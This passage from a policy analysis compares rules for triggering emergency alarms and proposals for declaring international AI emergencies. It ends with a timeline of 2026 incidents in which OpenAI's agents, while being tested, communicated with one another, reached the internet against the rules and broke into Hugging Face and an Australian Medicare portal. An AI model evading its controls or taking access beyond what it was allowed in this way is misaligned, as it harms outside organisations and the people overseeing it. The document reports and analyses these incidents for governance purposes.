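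Holders can also share a reluctance to act, even when their information differs. For example, OCHA asked 14 governments for search teams in north-west Syria, and none agreed. If each had independently had a 20% chance of agreeing, the chance that at least one would agree was about 96%. That none did suggests that they were weighing the same considerations, so approaching 14 governments was not much better than approaching one or two.

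### The unilateralist's curse

The false alarms under an any-one rule are one case of a more general problem. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups in which any member can take an action that affects everyone. They assumed that all the members want only what is good for the group, but that each can misjudge whether the action is good. If everyone acts on their own judgment, the group will take harmful actions too often, because the member with the most optimistic estimate decides for the others.

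One of their examples involves 20 technologically advanced nations, each able to cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide that the risks are too great, and one goes ahead. In a real case, the landowner Thomas Austin introduced a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859 for hunting. Many others could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits later destroyed large areas of farmland.

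In the model, each person's estimate of the action is its true value, which may be negative, plus an independent random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. By the same formula as for the any-one rule, the chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 97% with 20.

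The opposite arrangement lets any one member of a group block an action. Bostrom and colleagues describe this as the same problem in reverse, and one of their examples is the UN Security Council veto, including its use by Russia and China over Syria. Aid convoys could enter north-west Syria without the government's consent only while the Council kept renewing a resolution. In July 2023, five months after the earthquakes, Russia vetoed the renewal, and the convoys then needed permission from Damascus.

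A rule that lets any one holder raise the alarm can make activation too easy, and a rule that requires everyone to agree can make it too hard. If all 20 holders in the earlier example had to raise the alarm, the chance of detecting a real emergency would be less than one in a billion. A committee that works by consensus is closer to the second rule than its members may realise. WHO's mpox committee could not reach consensus in July 2022, so Tedros had to decide without it.

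The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that acting without other people's consent has usually turned out well. Bostrom and colleagues accept that the historical record may not favour their remedy, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers when most colleagues with the same access presumably would not have. But they suggest that good unilateral acts may be more memorable, and that earlier societies were perhaps so deferential that some rashness helped.

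Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the theory but thinks existing institutions often already deal with the problem. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse matters most where such protection is missing, as is likely for rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He puts future AI in all three groups.

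His drug example applies well to emergency networks. A single mistaken request to the Charter can't do much damage, because the agencies can still decline to take the images.

### Remedies and how well they suit alarms

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who care about the common good become less willing to act alone. They suggest three ways of following it. People can pool their information and reasoning before deciding. They can raise their own standard of proof to allow for others making the same decision. Or they can leave the decision to a group or one of its members, whatever they privately think.

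Emergency networks already use versions of all three. The Start Fund's members pool what they know in a 24-hour survey before the committee votes. Simulated activations for new users of the Charter probably make them more careful about requests, although that isn't their stated purpose. WHO's members leave the declaration to one official. This resembles a rule that Bostrom and colleagues offer half in jest, in which the tallest person in the group decides. In their simulation with five people, the rule did nearly as well as much more sophisticated methods, because one person's errors are not biased towards acting. However, it doesn't protect the group from that person's bad judgment.

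Raising one's own standard for acting can work without any communication. In the model, the best threshold for action rises from 0.54 with two people to 1 with four. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, another forum post, explains the reasoning. A careful person would think that their choice matters only if nobody else acts, in which case everyone else must have concluded that acting is a bad idea. With 15 people whose impressions are right 75% of the time, someone with a favourable impression should act only about 15% of the time. A reader pointed out in the comments that this calculation assumes the errors are independent.

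This advice could be dangerous when applied to alarms. A scientist deciding whether to publish a risky paper can reasonably treat other scientists' silence as a sign of doubt, because they had the same results and thought about them. A health official who sees strange cases in one district can't read the silence of officials elsewhere the same way, because they probably haven't seen the cases. Silence in a warning system often means that nobody has looked. A trigger holder who becomes more cautious because no one else has called will tend to miss more emergencies.

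Majority voting has a similar problem. Bostrom and colleagues found that it came close to the best possible result in their simulation, but the jury theorem they cite requires each voter to be more likely right than wrong. The 20 holders in the earlier example each detect only 30% of emergencies, so the chance that 11 or more detect the same one is 1.7%. A vote would nearly always go against activation, even in a real emergency. The Start Fund avoids this because its committee votes after the survey, when the information has spread.

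A rule that two, three or four holders must agree falls between an any-one rule and a majority vote, and it suits warning systems better than either. None of the five networks has such a rule. The Start Fund comes closest, with a committee that votes after someone else has raised the alert. In practice, a holder who needs two colleagues to agree will telephone them and explain the evidence. That is quick and useful, but their judgments are then no longer independent, so the real improvement is probably smaller than in the table. Even quick calls take time, which matters more for a missile or a computer worm than for a drought.

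### Does the cost of activation explain the number of triggers?

The Charter and the scale-up, discussed earlier, suggest that networks allow many triggers when activation puts little burden on others, and few when the burden is heavy. The arithmetic gives a reason to expect this, since the best value of k rises as false alarms do more harm. It also suggests that k should be lower when an activation can be undone. Suppose a missed emergency is 50 times as bad as a false alarm that runs for the full six months of a scale-up. If leaders could cancel a mistaken scale-up after a week, it would waste about 1/26 as much. A missed emergency would then be about 1,300 times as bad as a false alarm, and the best rule would fall from any four of 20 to any two.

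The Charter and the scale-up can't serve as tests of this hypothesis, because the hypothesis came from them. The best evidence is the Start Fund, where the rule differs between steps of the same system. Any member can raise an alert, which places little burden on the others, but spending the money can't be undone and requires a committee's decision.

Any country can activate the EU mechanism, even though the aid may cost millions, because activation only circulates a request. Where a request can commit equipment against its host's wishes, as with the rescEU reserve, the Commission makes the decision. The mechanism therefore fits the pattern in which fewer people can approve a step when approving it is expensive.

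WHO is the hardest case for the hypothesis. A declaration commits other governments to almost nothing, so the hypothesis predicts many declarers, but until 2024 there was only one. The hypothesis could still hold if we also count what the affected country loses when others overreact. Counting those losses is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis too easy to defend, because almost any system can seem to harm someone. Africa CDC's power to declare emergencies is evidence against the hypothesis, because it added a second declarer without making bans any less harmful to the country concerned.

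The other explanation was that members accept easy triggers because they can refuse to help. It fits the Charter and most of the EU mechanism. It fits WHO and the scale-up less well, because they also leave members largely free to choose how they respond, yet each has a single declarer. The burden that activation puts on others explains more of the five cases, provided that it includes the harm done by other people's reactions.

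Five systems are too few to settle the matter, particularly as the costs here are rough judgments made with the answer already known. They also can't separate the effect of cost from that of reversibility, because most of the systems that are cheap to activate are also easy to stop. Aircraft from rescEU are an exception. They are expensive but can fly home the next day, and a single body controls them, which hints that cost matters more than reversibility. Bostrom and colleagues describe the opposite case, a cheap act that nobody can undo. In the late 1970s a magazine, the Progressive, pieced together and published the workings of the hydrogen bomb, which governments had kept secret.

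Public warnings can be similarly hard to undo. A network can cancel an activation that only moves satellites or staff, but it can't make airlines, investors or frightened people forget an announcement. The hardest part of a scale-up to end has been what it means to the public. A trigger that alerts other agencies privately could therefore be much easier to share among many holders than one that alerts the public, even if both start the same work.

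## Proposals for declaring an international AI emergency

It is easier to let many parties issue private alerts than public ones, and private alerts are nearly all that governments have arranged for AI. Laws in the EU and California require developers to report some incidents to officials, and the United States and China have agreed to warn each other about serious ones. No international body appears to have the power to declare an AI emergency. Several lawyers, researchers and UN officials want to change that, but they disagree on who should be able to start the response.

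### What exists in late 2026

The EU's AI Act and SB 53, California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, both require developers to report certain incidents to public authorities. In California, the reports go to the state's Office of Emergency Services. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) compared the two laws as they stood in April 2026 and found that both usually require a report only after someone has suffered harm. The AI Act covers "serious incidents", such as serious harm to a person's health. SB 53 covers "critical safety incidents", with numerical thresholds of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses.

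The harm test applies even to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow whoever holds them to run it. Under California's SB 53, a developer would have to report the theft only if it led to death, injury or property damage, and the developer might never learn of that harm. SB 53 requires a report without harm in one case, when a model deceives its developer to get around safety controls. Under both laws the company reports to a public office, but neither law triggers an agreed international response.

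Several governments also run AI safety or security institutes, which test advanced models and cooperate through an international network. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, says the institutes already run joint tests. Their agreements with leading companies give them access that other public bodies lack. So far they have mainly done research, monitored risks and given advice.

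The newest arrangement is between the two leading AI powers. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue had begun and that the two countries were establishing a direct channel for promptly warning each other of serious incidents, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). The channel was therefore still a plan, and EconoTimes also described it as one (*U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026).

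Trump and Xi met again in China later that month. Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

If the incident channel works as Bessent described, either government will be able to send a warning without the other's consent. This is distributed triggering limited to two governments. Neither has publicly defined a serious incident or said what a government must do when it receives a warning. Other countries would learn of a warning only if Washington or Beijing chose to tell them.

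In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (October 2026, in Spanish), Lee and Hedlin raise a more basic problem, that the governments may have nothing to send. No US federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, and two bills on the subject have stalled in Congress. A voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September commits them to find and fix safety problems but not to report them to a regulator. The administration's "Super Intelligence Force" is working on ways to report incidents to the government, but it can't make companies use them.

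The main US testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, against almost $90 million for the British institute, although American developers released 59 notable models in 2025 and British developers released one. China's government has more power over its companies and has recently required safety tests and protection against loss of control, but it divides oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised institute. An American or Chinese official might want to use the channel but know less about an incident than the company's engineers.

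### No agreed declarer

In March 2026, Wilkinson and colleagues concluded that no international institution yet looked well suited to handling a global AI crisis. The UN Security Council discussed the dangers of AI in September, but many members warned it not to intrude on the work of other UN bodies. In October, a former chief of staff of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, wrote that the question of who is in charge if AI goes wrong "remains unanswered" (IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge*).

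Existing officials could still declare emergencies over some effects of an AI failure. If someone used AI to make and release a dangerous virus, WHO's Director-General could declare a health emergency, since the health regulations apply whether an outbreak is natural or deliberate. No official could make an equivalent declaration if an AI system spread through computer networks and disabled payments.

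UN Secretary-General António Guterres was still calling for a global AI safety framework on 24 November (Emirates 24|7, *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards*, 2026).

### The United Nations as coordinator

Jon Truby of the Centre for International Law at the National University of Singapore makes the most direct proposal for a declaration. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, published in TIME in December 2025, he argues that governments have worked on preventing harm from AI but have no plan for responding to it. He thinks they already have most of the legal tools, and cites as precedents WHO's emergency powers, the treaties on nuclear accidents, an agreement that speeds up the use of satellite telephones after disasters, and the contact points that let police forces cooperate on cybercrime at any hour.

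Truby would define an AI emergency as an extraordinary event, caused by the development, use or malfunction of AI, that threatens severe harm across borders and exceeds any single country's ability to cope. The definition would also cover events where governments only suspect that AI is involved. Like WHO's definition of a health emergency, this sets a high threshold for seriousness and a low one for proof. The low threshold for proof suits AI, because investigators may need weeks to establish why a network failed. The condition about a single country's ability to cope is more awkward, because the United States could cope with a failure that overwhelmed Kenya, and a government that wanted to avoid a declaration could claim to be managing.

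Every country would have a 24-hour contact point. A common severity scale would help officials decide when to raise an international alert, and a named global coordinator could quickly convene governments and experts. Governments would also agree in advance on containment measures, such as slowing high-risk AI services or returning power stations and other critical infrastructure to manual control. If ordinary communications failed, officials would use authenticated radio messages.

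Truby would place all this under the UN, because alliances would not contain an AI emergency and poorer countries would need technical help. The coordinator can convene a meeting, just as the head of any organisation on the UN's humanitarian committee can ask for one, but Truby doesn't specify whether the coordinator could declare an emergency against members' wishes, or whether a request from one contact point would oblige the coordinator to act. If it did, any of nearly 200 countries could start the process. Otherwise, the coordinator alone would declare emergencies, with many contact points supplying information, much as at WHO.

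*AI and Systemic Risk* (2025), published on Yves Smith's blog Naked Capitalism, found it bizarre that Truby's article treated panic as the real danger when essential systems might break down in ways that nobody could readily fix. The criticism is partly unfair, because Truby does propose containment measures. But he thinks the technical manuals for restoring networks already exist, which is doubtful for a failure that nobody has seen before. If no such manuals exist, declaring an emergency would bring governments together but give them little to do.

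In a second TIME article, Truby considers a superintelligent system that has escaped human control. *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, a summary from his institute, the Centre for International Law, describes a UN-backed framework with warning signs, crisis triggers, shutdown measures and one authorised channel for communicating with the system and containing it. He fears that separate national or corporate reactions would be dangerous. A single channel makes sense if governments might have to negotiate with a system that could play them off against one another, but it doesn't require a single trigger. The laboratory or country that first noticed the escape could alert the others before anyone spoke for them all.

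In 2021 Guterres made a more general proposal, an "emergency platform" for shocks that hit many countries and sectors at once. The Secretary-General alone would decide when to convene it, and it would bring together governments, UN agencies, companies and others for a limited time. Guterres's more detailed version of 2023 included large-scale disruption in cyberspace among the possible causes. Governments did not create the platform when they adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad UN agreement, in 2024.

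Finland, Norway and more than 20 other countries have proposed an international agency to oversee the most advanced AI, along with shared safety protocols and compulsory risk assessments before release. These measures are mostly preventive, although such an agency would be an obvious candidate to declare emergencies.

Any UN plan needs the cooperation of the countries where the leading developers are based. According to VOA, Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. His administration might accept a coordinator with no power over companies, but it would almost certainly reject a UN official who could order an American developer to slow its services.

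### National institutes and automatic triggers

Wilkinson and colleagues assume that governments will not agree on much before a crisis. They studied the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry computer attack of 2017 and Covid-19, and concluded that governments respond best when they can build on existing institutions. They also recommend drafting agreements in advance. A US-led draft on cutting a group of powerful greenhouse gases was ready years before governments adopted the Kigali Amendment in 2016, and having it ready made agreement quicker once a deal became politically possible.

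Under the proposal, governments would give the AI institutes formal crisis duties and the money to carry them out. Each government would also prepare emergency powers that take effect automatically under preset conditions. Officials could then demand data from companies at short notice, temporarily restrict an AI system's operation and contact other countries through agreed channels, subject to the courts and transparency rules. Teams of experts from several countries would help diagnose the problem and would probably be based in the institutes' network.

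This is closer to distributed triggering than Truby's plan is, because any participating government could activate its own powers and then call on the others. An automatic trigger also leaves less room for the hesitation that delayed WHO's response to Ebola in 2014. But unless a machine can measure the trigger, someone must still judge whether the conditions have been met, and that judgment can be as slow as the one that starts the timetable for a UN scale-up.

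The triggers would also depend heavily on what companies disclose because, as Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, private companies hold most of the information about how AI systems behave and fail. If 20 governments all rely on one developer's report, having 20 triggers adds little. They suggest that outsiders could watch AI systems through their public interfaces for unusual behaviour, though they call this insufficient. That would provide a second source of evidence but would miss systems that companies use only internally.

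According to the paper, the expert teams would probably start among allies, which already share intelligence. This is realistic but leaves out China and most poorer countries. Regional crisis hubs and shared monitoring facilities, which Wilkinson and colleagues also propose, could help countries that lack an institute of their own. UNOSAT already does something similar in satellite mapping by requesting images for countries that can't or don't ask for themselves.

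China has begun to plan for AI emergencies at home. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) recounts that Xi called in April 2025 for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI. In September 2024, leading Chinese scientists had signed an international statement asking governments to create institutions for AI emergency preparedness. China's general emergency system has four phases: prevention, warning, response and recovery. The 2025 paper suggests that in the first two, models be tested for dangerous capabilities and stronger safeguards be prepared for each level of danger, as some Western developers already do. The first trigger would then be a test result, often from the developer itself, before any incident had happened. Because the system is national, other countries would hear of a warning only if Beijing passed it on.

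### Eight criteria and ten incidents

All of these plans need a rule for deciding which incidents deserve an international response. Gomez and colleagues offer the most detailed one and have tried it on real cases. They started with 27 possible considerations, drawn from AI laws and from fields such as public health and finance, and reduced them to eight criteria. Officials would apply the criteria in sequence and classify each incident as "escalate" if it needs international coordination, "alert" if countries should share information or offer support, or "discard" if it needs no international response.

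| Criterion | Question | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI causation | Was AI a causal factor, and how confident are assessors? | If not, discard |
| 2. Scope | Do existing rules exclude this kind of event, such as military use? | If so, discard |
| 3. Immediate escalation | Did AI help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did weights leak, or did the developer lose control? | Escalate without waiting for harm |
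| 4. Pattern | Does it share a root cause with other recent incidents? | Assess them together |
| 5. Harm | What kind of harm occurred, and does it reach level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Escalate if criterion 6 is also met |
| 6. Spread | Does containing it require several countries to coordinate? | Can lead to an alert even when harm is less severe |
| 7. Irreversibility | Would permanent damage in one country affect others? | A separate reason for concern |
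| 8. Near miss | Did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that other systems or countries share? | Alert |

The third criterion resembles WHO's short list of diseases that governments must always report. Gomez and colleagues justify it by arguing that there is little time to intervene, the potential harm is severe and irreversible, and no single organisation can see both the cause and the consequences.

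They then asked whether the framework would have escalated each of ten documented incidents, at which step, and on what evidence at different times. The incidents covered the main risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI and some newer risks. They also varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result would change.

| Incident | What happened | Outcome |
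|---|---|---|
| Cyber-espionage | A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code against critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Sexualised deepfakes | Users of xAI's Grok made about 6,700 images an hour at the peak without consent, some of them of children | Escalate |
| Exposed database | Researchers got into a database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, in under three minutes | Alert |
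| Psychological harm | OpenAI reported about 500,000 weekly ChatGPT users with risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| Hostile coding agent | An AI agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code | Alert |
| Alleged ricin plot | Indian police disrupted a plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Military targeting | Israeli forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
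| Missed warning | OpenAI allegedly did not tell police about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian influence campaign | Russian military intelligence funded the mass production of fake news with AI | Escalate |
| Poisoned training data | A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda for chatbots to learn from | Escalate |

Five incidents led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no response. The framework worked best on sudden, severe events in which AI clearly played a part. The espionage campaign, for example, met the third criterion and went straight to escalation.

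The discarded cases show how much depends on the first two criteria. Gomez and colleagues dropped the ricin plot because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, although their framework would have called for immediate escalation if AI had helped the plotters, since ricin is a poison. Truby's definition would have kept the case under consideration if the suspicion of AI involvement was credible. The missed warning also failed the test of AI involvement, because AI could have detected the danger but did not cause it. Existing rules did not cover the military case, although the framework itself has no exclusions.

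Two of the escalations are less certain than they appear in the table. Escalating a case on the harm criterion requires a score of at least 4, but Gomez and colleagues report that neither the deepfakes nor the psychological harm reached 4 in any one category. Elsewhere they score the combined harm of the deepfakes at 4 to 5 by treating millions of images as one incident. Both escalations therefore seem to rest on a judgment that the combined harm was severe, which the written scale doesn't quite support. The two Russian cases also overlap, because the network of websites is part of the larger campaign. Counting them as one case would leave four escalations out of nine.

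### Why slow harms and near misses slip through

Gomez and colleagues focus more on why existing laws miss incidents than on their own score. Under SB 53, a developer considers one incident at a time. Each deepfake might rate only 2 or 3 out of 5, and no single chatbot conversation would look like an emergency. It is usually impossible to tell whether one distressed user would have been well without the chatbot. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to assess computer failures together when they share a cause, which gives the fourth criterion a working precedent.

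Combining incidents creates a new problem because some harms never stop. A chatbot used worldwide is always affecting people in several countries. If that alone justified escalation, the alert would be permanent, and officials would soon ignore it. The UN's old Level 3 system had a similar problem when its declaration for Syria lasted six years.

Gomez and colleagues propose borrowing a method from banks, which expect some fraud and act only when losses exceed a set tolerance. Developers and regulators would agree on categories of harm, measure them continuously, and then decide which changes would trigger a report. For instance, a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude found that fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to undermine users' control over their own judgment or lives, but that the share had grown between late 2024 and late 2025. Setting a tolerance could help catch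 such growth, which a review of single conversations would miss.

The method can also miss harms that are already common when monitoring starts, because they become part of the baseline. A service that has always harmed one user in a thousand would look normal until that rate rose. If each developer chose its own baseline, the figures would also be hard to compare.

Near misses go unreported for a different reason. Most of the triggers in the two laws require harm, and according to Gomez and colleagues, no binding AI framework requires anyone to report a near miss. A developer may see its model explain how to make a weapon without knowing what the user did next, while the police may find the weapon without knowing about the model. Gomez and colleagues call this detection asymmetry and argue for compulsory reporting because the developer has the evidence but the least reason to share it. Aviation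 deals with the problem by investigating near misses without assigning blame.

Under the eight criteria, the Moltbook exposure led only to an alert, even though researchers could see about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million digital keys that let programs use online services. The actual harm was limited, while the potential harm was rated 4 to 5. An alert seems reasonable, since other platforms may have needed to check their own databases but governments had nothing to contain.

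### The limits of a desk exercise

Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents can't represent every risk and that other assessors might have scored them differently. They recommend exercises involving people from several kinds of organisation. The team tested its own framework on incidents it had chosen to cover different risks, and a random sample might have given quite different proportions. Most of the cases come from a public database of well over 1,000 incidents.

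The test is weak evidence about false alarms because it used only incidents that someone had found notable enough to document. An official on duty would see many ordinary faults for every case like these. A fair test would mix in a few hundred trivial incidents and have people who did not design the criteria sort them all.

The participants in the exercise also did not face a company's lawyers or an angry minister. Officials using a flowchart for AI incidents could be tempted to let fear of the reaction influence them, as WHO's advisers were over Ebola in 2019, and to score an incident at 3 when the criteria called for 4.

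The framework also doesn't designate who should apply its eight criteria, and there is currently no designated recipient for escalated cases. *When should an AI incident trigger an international response?*, Gomez and Machado's shorter account for general readers, discusses laws that make developers responsible for escalation, but an institute, a UN coordinator or a company could each apply the criteria. The criteria are best understood as a threshold that any of the other proposals could adopt.

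### One centre or several

Researchers have argued for years about whether AI needs a central international institution. In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp (2020) found that a central body could be efficient and politically powerful, but could also be slow and brittle. They warned that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmented governance. In *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick (2024) expected a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, which is close to a polycentric regime.

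Slowness is the most serious of these objections in an emergency, because a month's delay by a single declarer does more damage in a fast-moving crisis than in setting technical standards. The usual complaint about fragmentation is forum shopping, in which governments or companies choose the institution that suits them best. Forum shopping can be useful for alarms, because an institute that fails to convince one body can try another. It also raises the risk of false alarms, since the body that is easiest to persuade decides for the rest.

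The influence campaigns in the Gomez test are good evidence for having several kinds of trigger holder. Intelligence agencies, journalists and independent auditors uncovered them. The AI companies' own systems showed no sign of them, so even sharing all of every developer's data would not have revealed them. An alarm that only companies could raise would miss such cases, and one that only AI institutes could raise might miss them too unless intelligence agencies and journalists had a way to alert the institutes.

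Truby's contact points and the institutes of Wilkinson and colleagues could all send warnings to a single office, which would then organise meetings and public statements. The two proposals conflict mainly over whether a government needs that office's agreement before asking others for help. Wilkinson and colleagues would let allies help one another immediately. Truby worries more about rival coalitions and people who have no say in them.

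None of these proposals uses the International Charter on satellite images as its model. Truby draws on health, nuclear, telecommunications and cybercrime rules, Wilkinson and colleagues on finance, cybersecurity and Covid-19, and Gomez and colleagues mainly on health, finance and aviation. A forum post, *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, comes closer because it draws on humanitarian coordination and disaster response. Applying the Charter's approach to AI is therefore an inference from disaster practice, and its supporters can't cite these authors as endorsing it.

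The proposed teams at the AI institutes are probably the closest match to the system in which disaster agencies request satellite images from space agencies. One institute could ask for help and others could send experts. But space agencies own their satellites and can photograph a flood without the requester's help. An AI institute investigating a foreign company's model would usually need the company to grant access, and that company might have the most to lose from an alarm.

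## The AI incidents of 2026 as a test

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI twice discovered that its AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, had broken into other organizations' computer systems. In June, an agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, though OpenAI didn't notice until August. In July, other agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Neither incident was a disaster, but the published accounts show who knew what, when they knew it, and whom they told, so we can work out what a shared alarm could have changed.

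### Hugging Face, May to July

| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Agents in training leave messages for one another and reach the internet against the rules | One team inside OpenAI |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags odd network activity from a cybersecurity test | OpenAI's on-call staff, who advise that the test can continue |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken control of an internal software service | OpenAI's incident responders, who tell the software's maker about the flaw the next day |
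| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | The public |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident affects OpenAI's data | Both companies, neither aware of the cause |
| 19 July | Another alert goes off at OpenAI | OpenAI's responders, who see no link to Hugging Face |
| 20 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face about stolen credentials and finds that its agents were probably responsible | Both companies |
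| 21 July | OpenAI announces its role | The public |

The dates come from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026. OpenAI had resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the attack, after fixing the flaw it had found. The leaders responsible for incidents did not yet realise that the agents were communicating with one another. The company accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

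Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes how OpenAI learned the truth. Its staff asked Hugging Face to cancel the stolen credentials and were told that Hugging Face had already done so. Hugging Face had also found one of OpenAI's network addresses in its own investigation. If Hugging Face had found the address by 17 July, the two companies could have solved the case that day by sharing what they knew.

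Outside confirmation of this timeline is limited. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's premises by two staff members of METR, which tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They studied what the agents did between 26 June and 13 July, according to the web version of the report, but Fortune (2026) says OpenAI asked them to cover only 7 to 13 July. In both accounts, the period studied ends before Hugging Face's announcement, so the report can't confirm what OpenAI knew in the week that followed.

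### The Medicare portal, June to September

The Australian record is better because it includes government correspondence. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament on 23 November. An OpenAI agent, researching medical spending as part of an internal test, entered the portal early on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in the United States). It retrieved non-public files, but OpenAI has found no evidence that the agent saw patient records.

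OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of past tests that it began after the Hugging Face attack. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at a public address for reporting security flaws. The email came just under 83 days after the breach. The usual figure of 84 days, which appears in TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, combines the American date of the breach with the Australian date of the email.

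Services Australia's staff read the email on the afternoon of 11 September and confirmed the flaw on 15 September, after a weekend. That day they told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute found out on 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told the public on 24 September and complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to inform the government (Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*).

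Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first, but had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information" (The Straits Times, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026).

OpenAI's email was inaccurate even after the extra month of checking. It said there was no evidence that the agent had accessed credentials, but the company later stated that the agent had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An early notice marked as provisional would have been no less accurate, and OpenAI could have corrected it as the investigation went on.

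### Four designs applied to both incidents

The next table gives the earliest date on which each of four possible alarm systems could have started a response. It optimistically assumes that each trigger holder acts on the day it learns enough to do so.

| Design | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Request by the affected state | 16 July | 11 September |
| Alert by any national AI institute | 16 July for the break-in, 21 July for its cause | Late July for a general warning, 19 September for this breach |
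| Developer's duty to notify | Between 26 May and 20 July, depending on what the duty covers | 12 August |
| Single international declarer | 21 July | 15 September |

**A request by the affected state** would have come after the attack on Hugging Face ended, unless the company had privately told officials sooner. Officials could then have asked AI developers to check their own systems for the stolen credentials. That might have identified OpenAI before 19 July, when its agents broke further into the company's internal network. But The Straits Times describes Hugging Face as an American firm, so the US government would have been dealing with two domestic companies and would have had little need for an international network.

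Australia did need foreign help. On 17 September its officials were still arranging a call for 22 September with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco. An agreed response could have required the company to supply engineers and records at once. That would have saved about a week in September, but it couldn't have made up for the time lost over the summer, when the government had nothing to ask about.

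An alert by a national AI institute would have depended on what information the institute had. Australia's institute learned of the Medicare breach after the intelligence agency did. After OpenAI explained the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, seven weeks before the email arrived, the institute might have warned government agencies to search their records.

National bodies can move that fast. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate issued guidance on using AI agents securely in cyber defence (Digital Policy Alert's *Signals Directorate published guidance on secure adoption of agentic artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). But a general warning might not have exposed the June breach. Kwon agreed at the hearing that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*).

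An institute with staff inside OpenAI could have known much earlier. The Australian parliamentary inquiry has recommended placing independent experts in leading AI companies to report safety incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). An expert with access to the company's information could have raised an alert about the Medicare breach by 12 August. An alert about Hugging Face could have come on 27 June, or even 26 May, if the expert had recognised the signs that OpenAI's managers missed.

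**A developer's duty to notify** would have applied earliest, but its value depends on the threshold for reporting. If OpenAI had been required to report only harm to outsiders, the duty would have begun on 20 July, the day it told Hugging Face anyway. A duty to report agents escaping their controls would have applied by 5 July at the latest. Outsiders could then have questioned the decision to resume testing two days later. They might well have accepted it, since OpenAI thought it had fixed the problem and the agents later exploited a different flaw.

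A duty to notify would have done more in Australia. The portal stayed online for 34 days after OpenAI recorded the breach. If OpenAI had reported it within 48 hours and officials had then taken as long as they did in September, the portal would have been offline by about 19 August. This would not have undone the June breach, but it would have given anyone else less time to find and exploit the same hole.

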